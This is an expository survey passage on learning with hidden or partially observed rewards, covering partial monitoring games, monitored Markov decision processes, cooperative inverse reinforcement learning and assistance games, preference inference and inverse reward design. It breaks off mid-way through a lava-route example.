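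Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, vary the loss for testing an apple. If the loss is more than 1/2, the game is hard. If it is positive but at most 1/2, the game is easy, because a test is then no worse than a guess when half the apples are rotten. If it is zero, the game is trivial, because the inspector can test every apple and lose nothing. Changing this loss moves the game through three of the four classes, although the signals stay the same.

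### What the signals have to reveal

In the general theory, two actions are neighbours if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. With the original losses and no cheap test, shipping and discarding are neighbours, because shipping is best when fewer than half the apples are rotten, discarding is best when more than half are, and the two are equally good at exactly half.

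Two neighbouring actions are globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference between their losses by combining the signals from all its actions. They are locally observable if it can do this using only the signals from those two actions and any others that are just as good at the switching point. When discarding reveals quality, shipping and discarding are locally observable. When only the test costing 1 reveals quality, they are globally but not locally observable, because the test is worse than both at the switching point.

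In linear algebra, let L(a, i) be the loss of action a when the outcome is i, and let S(a, i) be the signal. Neighbours a and b are globally observable if there are numbers v(c, s), one for each action c and signal s, such that

Σ v(c, S(c, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i) for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all actions c. Local observability also requires v(c, s) to be zero for every action that is worse than a and b at their switching point.

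For shipping and discarding, the right-hand side is 1 if the apple is rotten and −1 if it is sound. In apple tasting, the inspector can set v to 1 for discarding and finding rot, to −1 for discarding and finding a sound apple, and to 0 for shipping. In the hopeless version, each action always produces the same signal, so the left-hand side is the same whether the apple is rotten or sound and cannot equal both 1 and −1.

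The inspector can use these numbers to keep a running estimate of how much more the packing house would have lost by shipping every apple than by discarding every apple. Suppose the inspector discards each apple with probability 0.2, then adds 5 to a total for each discarded apple that was rotten, subtracts 5 for each discarded apple that was sound, and adds nothing for shipped apples. On average, each rotten apple raises the total by 1 and each sound one lowers it by 1. The inspector can do this without ever learning how any shipped apple turned out.

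The equation contains only differences between losses. Suppose the packing house also pays a levy of either 0 or 5 on every apple, whatever the inspector does with it, and the inspector never learns the amount. After cutting open a rotten apple, the inspector knows that discarding it was right but not whether the loss was 0 or 5. The levy adds the same amount to the loss of both actions, so it changes neither the regret nor the difficulty of the game. The learner therefore needs feedback that lets it compare the actions it might choose, but it does not need to see its score.

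Some learners observe only differences between rewards. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, describe a version of the "duelling bandit" problem in which the learner picks two options at a time and collects both rewards without seeing them. It observes only a noisy measurement of their difference. A person's choice between two options can provide similar information.

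### The classification theorem

The theorem covers every game with finitely many actions and outcomes. The last two columns of the table leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | All neighbours locally observable | √n | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | All neighbours globally observable, but not all locally | n^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
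| Hopeless | Some neighbours not even globally observable | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

No game has a rate in between, such as n^0.6. In easy and hard games, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving it takes about four times as many rounds in an easy game and eight times as many in a hard one. In a hopeless game, the average does not shrink however long the learner plays.

The proof took 17 years. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that, in any finite game, either some learner keeps its regret to about n^(3/4) or every learner has regret proportional to n in the worst case. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the n^(3/4) rate to n^(2/3), proved that no learner can beat n^(2/3) in the game with the costly test, and asked which games allow a better rate. Antos and colleagues answered this for almost all games with two outcomes and proved that no learner can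 beat √n in the easy ones. Foster and Rakhlin published an algorithm for locally observable games in 2012. In 2014 Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári extended the classification to more than two outcomes and proved the lower limit for hard games.

The 2014 result still left out games with an informative action that is never the only best one. A test that costs exactly 1/2 is one such action because it ties with shipping and discarding when exactly half the apples are rotten and is worse than one of them otherwise. For one game of this kind, Antos and colleagues could show only that the regret grew at least as fast as √n and no faster than n^(2/3). Lattimore and Szepesvári then showed that √n is achievable in every locally observable game by giving an algorithm that achieves it. The older algorithm tried such actions only at a small fixed rate, which was not enough. The new one gives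 them some of the probability it would otherwise give to their neighbours. Lattimore and Szepesvári also corrected mistakes in the earlier proofs.

Even when the signals are good enough, a learner can fail by never taking the action that produces them. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they choose the action that would be best in the most favourable case that fits the evidence. The test that costs 1 is not the best action in any of the possible cases, so an optimistic inspector never orders it.

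Kirschner and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule called information-directed sampling, for games in which the outcomes are random. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise the ratio

(expected extra loss)² / (expected information).

Suppose shipping looks best but may lose up to 0.01 more per apple than the best action, while testing may lose up to 0.5 more than the best action. If only tests provide information, the ratio is smallest when the inspector tests about one apple in 49. Once the possible loss from shipping has shrunk to 0.001, an inspector following the rule tests only one in 499. Kirschner and colleagues prove that this rule comes close to the best possible rate in every game with finitely many actions.

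### When a monitor hides the reward

Each of the inspector's choices affects only one apple, but a household robot's actions also affect what it can do later and whether anyone will be there to judge it. The monitored Markov decision process, introduced in 2024, is a framework for such tasks. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward or a blank. The monitor has its own state, which the agent may be able to change by pressing a button or asking for feedback, often with a penalty. The agent's task is to maximise the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalties.

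The agent and the inspector lack different information. The agent can see the state of the environment, but it does not know the reward function in advance and has to learn it from the rewards that the monitor shows.

The learner also has to decide how to treat steps where it doesn't see its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways of doing this in a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The robot sees its reward only if it asks to be monitored, which subtracts another 0.2. A robot that counted each missing reward as zero kept asking, because watering appeared to be worth nothing unless it was monitored. A robot that ignored steps with missing rewards learned to ask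 whenever it watered a plant. A third robot used the rewards it had seen to train a model that predicted the missing ones. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

The third method works only if the agent sees enough rewards to train the model, and optimism can prevent this. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it sees no reward, it has no reason to revise its estimate, and it takes the small coin again.

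The solution separates exploration from reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and makes the least-tried combination its next target. It heads for the target if log t divided by the number of tries exceeds a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. With a threshold of 1, it explores after 1,000 steps if it has tried some combination six times or fewer, and after a million steps if it has tried one 13 times or fewer. Exploration therefore takes up a shrinking share of its time. To learn how to reach each target, the agent gives itself a temporary reward for arriving there, as the reward-free explorer did, and the monitor cannot hide this reward.

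Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep reaching every combination of state and action, the monitor must be able to show each reward in at least some circumstances, and any reward it shows must be the true one. They tested the method with five kinds of monitor, including one that hid nonzero rewards half the time and one with several experts, only one of whom was available at a time. Over 100 runs of each task, their method was the only one of six that found the best policy in most runs with every monitor. When the agent could see every reward and actions had predictable results, plain optimism worked best.

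### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because no sensor covers part of a building. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Exploration cannot reveal which policy is best, so the paper uses a different definition of optimality.

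If some rewards stay hidden, the agent can never tell the real task apart from tasks that have the same states, effects of actions and monitor but different hidden rewards. In the worst of these possible tasks, every hidden reward has its lowest possible value. A policy is minimax-optimal if it is the best policy for that worst task. In the example, the agent assumes that there is a snake on the left and takes the gold. If the agent can eventually see every reward, only the real task remains possible, and minimax-optimality reduces to ordinary optimality.

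The minimax standard does not depend on how likely the worst case is. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. An agent that maximised its expected reward would go left if it thought the chance of treasure was above about 92 percent. A minimax-optimal agent would take the gold even if it thought the chance was 99 percent.

Pessimism may also keep an agent from ever looking for rewards it could see, because it assumes the worst about every reward it has not yet seen. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it seeks out rewards it has never seen, and in the rest it assumes the worst about them and tries to score well. After N failed attempts to see a reward, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at no more than 1 − e^(−β/N), where β controls its persistence. With β = 3, this limit is 26 percent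 after 10 failures and 3 percent after 100, so the algorithm gradually tries less often to see that reward.

They prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy can be noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ is 5 percent instead of 100 percent, the limit is 20 times as high. In a simpler setting, they show that no method can avoid an increase of roughly this size.

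The new algorithm did better than the 2024 method in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well in the other five. It also learned the minimax-optimal policy in a maze where certain squares had a hidden reward of −10, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time. With an accurate model of the monitor, it needed 30 percent fewer steps on average. The 2024 method kept visiting the −10 squares because it started with random estimates of their rewards and nothing it observed changed them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the 2024 method would eventually have learned to avoid those squares if it had started with pessimistic estimates. The test also favoured pessimism, since the hidden rewards were as low as they could be.

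A hidden reward does not always matter. Kazemipour and colleagues call a task unsolvable if even one reward can never be seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call it unsolvable only when no single policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. If the left-hand path could lead only to a snake or an empty box, taking the gold would be best either way. The agent would never learn which was there, but it would lose nothing, just as the inspector loses nothing by not knowing the levy.

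### Guessing from similar cases

Agents can sometimes infer a hidden reward from visible ones. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The robot predicted rewards with a neural network trained on that half, and the predictions were about as accurate in the other half. The robot watered the plants properly on both sides. The task is unsolvable by either definition, because the robot's observations do not rule out a world in which watering plants on the right is bad. The robot succeeded because the plants on both sides had the same needs.

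The same method failed when the unmonitored half also contained cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. The model's average squared error was more than two billion times as large for hidden rewards as for visible ones, partly because it predicted the visible ones almost perfectly.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models gave similar rewards for familiar plants but could give different rewards for new ones. At each stage of training, the robot drew ten models at random and improved its policy according to the most pessimistic one. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, this reduced watering of one kind from about 4 times per episode to 0.8, although the first figure varied widely between runs. The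 robot watered familiar plants slightly more often than before. It would be just as reluctant to water an unfamiliar plant that needed water.

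## An assistant that must learn what its user wants

The watering robot could see at least some of its rewards. A personal assistant may see none, because its user can recognise a good result but cannot write down a formula for one or score every step. Most of what the assistant can learn about its measure comes from watching what the user does.

The 1995 framework did not cover this case, since Russell and Subramanian treated the performance measure as part of a problem that the designer already understood. Over the next 25 years, Russell came to think that designers can rarely write such a measure down correctly and should build machines that allow for this.

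### How Russell's view changed

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he suggested using it in science to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also proposed it for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from a demonstration.

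*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a machine its objective. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own, which doesn't help the person. The paper instead gives the robot the fixed aim of increasing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes that the human acts as if the robot were not there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask questions. The paper therefore treats the human and the robot as two players on the same team rather than as observed and observer, in what researchers now call an assistance game.

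In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned the idea into three principles for designing machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which can include writing a reward function. The fourth edition of the textbook then took up the idea. Russell has remarked that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but mostly kept assuming that the objective was certain.

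As in the 1995 framework, the measure belongs to someone outside the machine. But the program now represents a set of candidate measures, with a probability for each, so the assistant also reasons about its own ignorance of the measure.

### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game with the following parts:

- a set S of world states, and sets A_H and A_R of actions for the human and the robot
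- probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each θ in Θ describes one thing the human might want
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- starting probabilities P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ. Both players know the starting probabilities, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both see the state, choose actions and see what the other did. The robot's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so it cannot use its rewards as clues. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

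Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ).

The measure U is this discounted sum at the true θ.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give a small kitchen example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, made from one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The reward is 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise. A robot with no idea which meal the human wants can still usefully prepare meat, because both recipes include it.

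### Why a belief is all the robot needs

Problems with two decision-makers who know different things are usually far harder than problems with one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees the state and all the actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the actual θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action.

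The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard type of problem in which one agent acts without seeing the full state. Here the full state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. In any such problem, the agent can act optimally if it knows the probability of each hidden state, and it can forget how it arrived at those probabilities. The coordinator already sees s, so it needs only b(θ), the probability of each θ. It has no information that the robot lacks, so the robot can calculate the same probabilities. After the human takes action a, Bayes' rule gives

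b′(θ) = b(θ) P(a | s, b, θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(a | s, b, θ′),

where P(a | s, b, θ) is the probability that a human who wants θ would do a, and the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. There is always a best pair of policies that depends on the past only through s and b. The same action can carry different information under different human policies, so the robot needs a model of how people act as well as a record of what they did.

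The coordinator still chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| rules for the human and |A_R| actions for the robot. In the kitchen example, each player has four actions, so there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations for two recipes and about 4.2 million for ten. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by calculating, for any plan the robot might follow, how a human who knows θ would respond. This leaves only the robot's four actions to compare, however many recipes there are, and the method still finds the best policy.

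The reduction assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people and robots cannot do this, and leave open how the two would coordinate.

### When uncertainty makes no difference

Once the robot has learned all it ever will about θ and acts alone, it should act exactly as if it were certain that the reward was the average of the candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by extending a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir.

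The proof is short. Let π be any policy for the robot, and let P_π(h) be the probability that it produces the history h of states and actions. Since θ does not affect what happens in the world and the robot gets no more evidence about it, P_π(h) is the same for every θ. The expected total reward is therefore

Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_h P_π(h) Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t; θ) = Σ_h P_π(h) Σ_t γ^t R̄(s_t, a_t),

where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average reward. The right-hand side is the value of π to a robot that knows its reward is R̄. The two robots value every policy equally, so the same policies are best for both. If the reward is linear in θ, then R̄ is simply the reward at the average θ.

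The step fails if evidence can still arrive. The robot's later actions then depend on the evidence, and the evidence depends on θ, so P_π(h) is no longer the same for every θ and the average cannot move inside the sum. Uncertainty about the measure therefore changes what a robot should do only when the robot might learn more. That uncertainty can then give it a reason to ask a question, to wait, or to let its user correct it or switch it off.

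### Paperclips and staples

An example from the 2016 paper shows how valuable evidence can be. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where the parameter θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

The mean-reward result implies that the robot needs only m, its average estimate of θ. Paperclips are worth 90m, staples 90(1 − m), and the mixture 50. The robot should make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and the mixture otherwise. With no evidence, m is 1/2, so the robot makes the mixture.

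A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. After seeing two paperclips, the robot knows that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, so its estimate is 3/4. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 67.5 on average. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples by the same reasoning, with the same average value.

Now suppose the human takes the robot's response into account. Two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, which gives a joint total of 92(1 − θ). One of each tells the robot that neither item is much more valuable than the other, so it makes the mixture, for a joint total of 1 + 50 = 51. These are equal when

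92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92.

Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50.

| What the robot can learn from | Value of the human's items | Value of the robot's items |
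|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.500 | 50.0000 |
| A human who ignores the robot | 1.500 | 67.5000 |
| A human who teaches | 1.494 | 67.7776 |
| θ itself | 1.500 | 67.7778 |

With teaching, the robot scores within about a ten-thousandth of a point of what it could score with full knowledge, although it still does not know θ. After the human makes two staples, for example, θ could be anything from 0 to 0.446. The robot only needs to know which of its three actions is best, and the human has three signals.

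Almost all the gain comes from watching the human's ordinary behaviour. Before the robot has seen anything, learning θ is worth up to 17.78 points to it. After it has watched a human who ignores it, learning θ is worth only another 0.28. Poor teaching can lower the robot's score. If the human made one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot's average would fall to 66.67, which is less than it earns with a human who ignores it.

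Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find good squares by itself. An expert who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher visited several good areas, and across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but not perfect, because many different rewards can make the same perfect route optimal.

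### A user who cannot correct the robot

A robot can misread a correction if it assumes its user is ignoring it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

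Let b be the robot's initial probability for A. A human who wants A and ignores the robot always starts at the side. One who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for A becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes shape B. If the human starts on top, the robot is certain that the human wants B and puts the last block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants A has no move that will produce it.

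The robot can do better by imagining a user who thinks about how a robot would react. Someone who wanted B could remove all doubt by starting on top, so a start at the side must mean A. This only works if the imagined robot makes occasional mistakes, since otherwise someone who wanted B would get it after either move and have no reason to prefer either. If the robot interprets moves this way, the user can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Signalling B also doesn't require a worse move, because starting on top is already correct for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling never reduces the reward.

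But the user may not be signalling. Suppose b is 0.2 and the user ignores the robot. The robot that doesn't allow for teaching always builds B and is wrong 20 percent of the time. The other robot builds A after every start at the side, so it is wrong whenever the user wanted B but started there, which is 40 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the second robot responds more to what the user does, and so gives the user more control, whether or not its model of the user is accurate. That is a good reason for someone to prefer it if they will use it often enough to learn the convention, but a weaker one if they will use it only once.

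### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

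A standard reinforcement learning method called PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the network also learns to choose actions directly by imitating the search's results.

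Training the assistant requires a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. The real people finished 25 percent of a house in three minutes. Models trained only to maximise reward finished about 80 percent in that time, and models that only imitated the recordings finished about 9 percent. The best compromise, which used imitation to guide a search for reward, finished 26 percent. The table shows how different assistants performed with this simulated human on houses outside the training set.

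| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

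In an earlier test, Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the network choose actions directly, and the assistant did just as well. Training had relied on explicit predictions of the goal, but the finished assistant did not have to use them to act well. The network had still learned to make those predictions, and its choices had to reflect what the human had done so far. A belief about θ is enough to choose well, but a program can choose equally well without calculating one as a separate step.

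This result solves only part of the game, because the simulated human follows a fixed policy and does not adjust its behaviour to teach the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with messages as actions and a task description that only a simulated user can see. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask what the user meant.

### What learning can guarantee

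AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will do well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, proves guarantees for a simpler game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see their reward. The guarantees are relative to the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight.

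They give efficient algorithms for both players that earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair would have earned. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 per round. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or only as √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy for the assistant. Over a million rounds, these shortfalls are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

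The figure of 63 percent comes from a well-known problem of choosing a short list. Suppose a user has three buttons and many moods, and the assistant has hundreds of playlists that each suit some of the moods. The assistant must assign a playlist to each button so that together the three suit as many moods as possible. The more playlists it has already chosen, the less another one adds, and for problems with this property, efficient methods can guarantee 63 percent of the best result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm for assistance games can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better with an ordinary user.

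The guarantees hold when the user's preferences change from round to round, but not when they change in response to what the players do. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the user can send one of two signals, and the assistant scores 1 for guessing the preference and 0 otherwise. For any signal, the assistant can give at most one guess a probability above one half. With only two signals, the assistant therefore guesses at least one preference correctly no more than half the time. An adversary who has watched the game so far can always pick that preference. The best fixed pair would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the players fall behind by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. Real preferences also respond to what an assistant does, but seldom in the most damaging way.

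The guarantees also require the human to follow a particular algorithm, which changes policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant can use any of a large family of learning methods. For a product that must work with untrained users, it would be more useful to prescribe the assistant's algorithm and give the human more freedom.

### Whether behaviour can reveal preferences

All these methods infer what people want from what they do, which requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot derive this assumption from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For any behaviour and any reward,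 some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was.

A common model of imperfect people makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person and β is a measure of rationality. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. They could have β = 1 and value tea one point more than coffee, or they could have β = −1, value coffee one point more, and tend to choose the worse option. Watching more choices of any kind does not show which is true, because reversing the signs of both the values and β leaves the behaviour the same.

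The perverse explanation is only slightly more complicated than the sensible one, so a preference for simplicity does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds very little to that program. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account of human biases needs a much longer program.

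They conclude that a machine needs some normative assumptions that it cannot learn from observation. They still see hope, because people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. An assistance game makes these assumptions explicit in its model of the human. Malik and colleagues' method accepts any model in which the probabilities of the human's actions depend on the values of those actions, and a designer who requires β to be positive rules out the perverse tea drinker. But the designer is then responsible for that choice, and the robot's later observations will not reveal whether it was a mistake.

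Laidlaw and colleagues could check their models because they had given each person a house to build, so they knew the goal and could measure how people pursued it. Researchers cannot assign people their deepest preferences. The method therefore works best where researchers can set realistic tasks and people approach their own tasks much as they approach the assigned ones.

### People without a single utility function

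The game also assumes that θ exists. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good. Someone may be unable to compare a week in the mountains with a week visiting relatives. If an assistant insists on an answer, the person may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes complete preferences will see such a person as less than fully rational.

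This misreading can affect what the robot does. If it concludes that the two holidays are equally valuable, a ten-euro discount on the train ticket for one of them should settle its choice. But a person who cannot compare the holidays may be just as undecided after the discount. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that designers stop assuming that preferences are complete, and that the robot explicitly record its uncertainty so that it can leave such decisions to the user. One way to do this is to model each person with several utility functions and infer a preference only where all of them agree.

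Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that this goes far enough. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so assuming that people have a utility function is itself a contestable claim about values. Keeping several functions only postpones the difficulty. When the machine acts, it must still weigh the values against one another, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time is impractical for a machine that makes many decisions.

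The last point is weaker for an assistant with one user and few hard choices, which can reasonably ask about the holiday. Spizzirri also limits the argument to specifications that have stopped changing in response to the people they serve. The argument still applies to assistance games, even though the robot keeps revising its belief about θ, because the designer fixes the set Θ in advance and Bayes' rule can only move probability among its members. If the user comes to care about something that no θ in the set describes, the robot will keep updating its belief and never consider the right answer.

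## A robot that treats its written reward as evidence

An assistant can learn what its user wants from the user's actions, including writing a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the performance measure, not as the measure itself.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later meets lava. Alice never meant her reward to cover lava, but it still assigns a number to lava squares, and a robot that takes this number literally may drive straight into the lava.

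Here the robot has to make up for the mistakes of a limited designer, whereas in the optimal reward problem a careful designer chose a reward to make up for the agent's limits.

### The assumption and its formula

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, which is the environment the designer had in mind.

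Each route through the environment has a list of features φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A list of weights w gives the value of each feature, so the route's total reward is w · φ. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the weights she really wants, and M the training environment. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes the robot takes in M when it follows w̃, then

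P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

The number β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any of them, and if it is very large, she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the candidate's initial probability, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every reward Alice could have written, where φ̃′ is the average features that reward would produce. Without Z(w), a candidate that valued every route highly would look probable whatever Alice wrote.

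### Two candidates that differ only on lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Alice can write one of two rewards. She writes the one that subtracts 3 for each grass square and 1 for any other square, which makes the robot take the dirt route. The other reward subtracts 1 for every square and would have made the robot cross the grass.

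The robot considers two candidates for the true reward and gives each a probability of one half. Both charge 1 for dirt and 3 for grass, but one charges 1 for lava and the other charges 11. Under either candidate, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the probability that Alice writes the first reward is therefore

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.998

under both candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies both initial probabilities by the same number, so each candidate still has a probability of one half.

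Under a candidate that penalised grass by only 1, the dirt route would be worth −6 and the grass route −4, so the probability of Alice's choice would be much lower, at 0.12. The reward Alice wrote is evidence about grass but not about lava. This would be true even if she could also have written rewards that penalise lava, because on a map without lava those rewards would produce the same two routes.

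The reward therefore leaves the robot's probabilities for lava unchanged. The method does not supply initial probabilities, and a reviewer asked what they should be in the NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

### Why the robot also has to avoid risk

Now suppose the robot is on a new map where the direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses ten squares of dirt.

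| | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Value if lava is harmless | −4 | −10 |
| Value if lava is dangerous | −14 | −10 |
| Average | −9 | −10 |
| Worst case | −14 | −10 |

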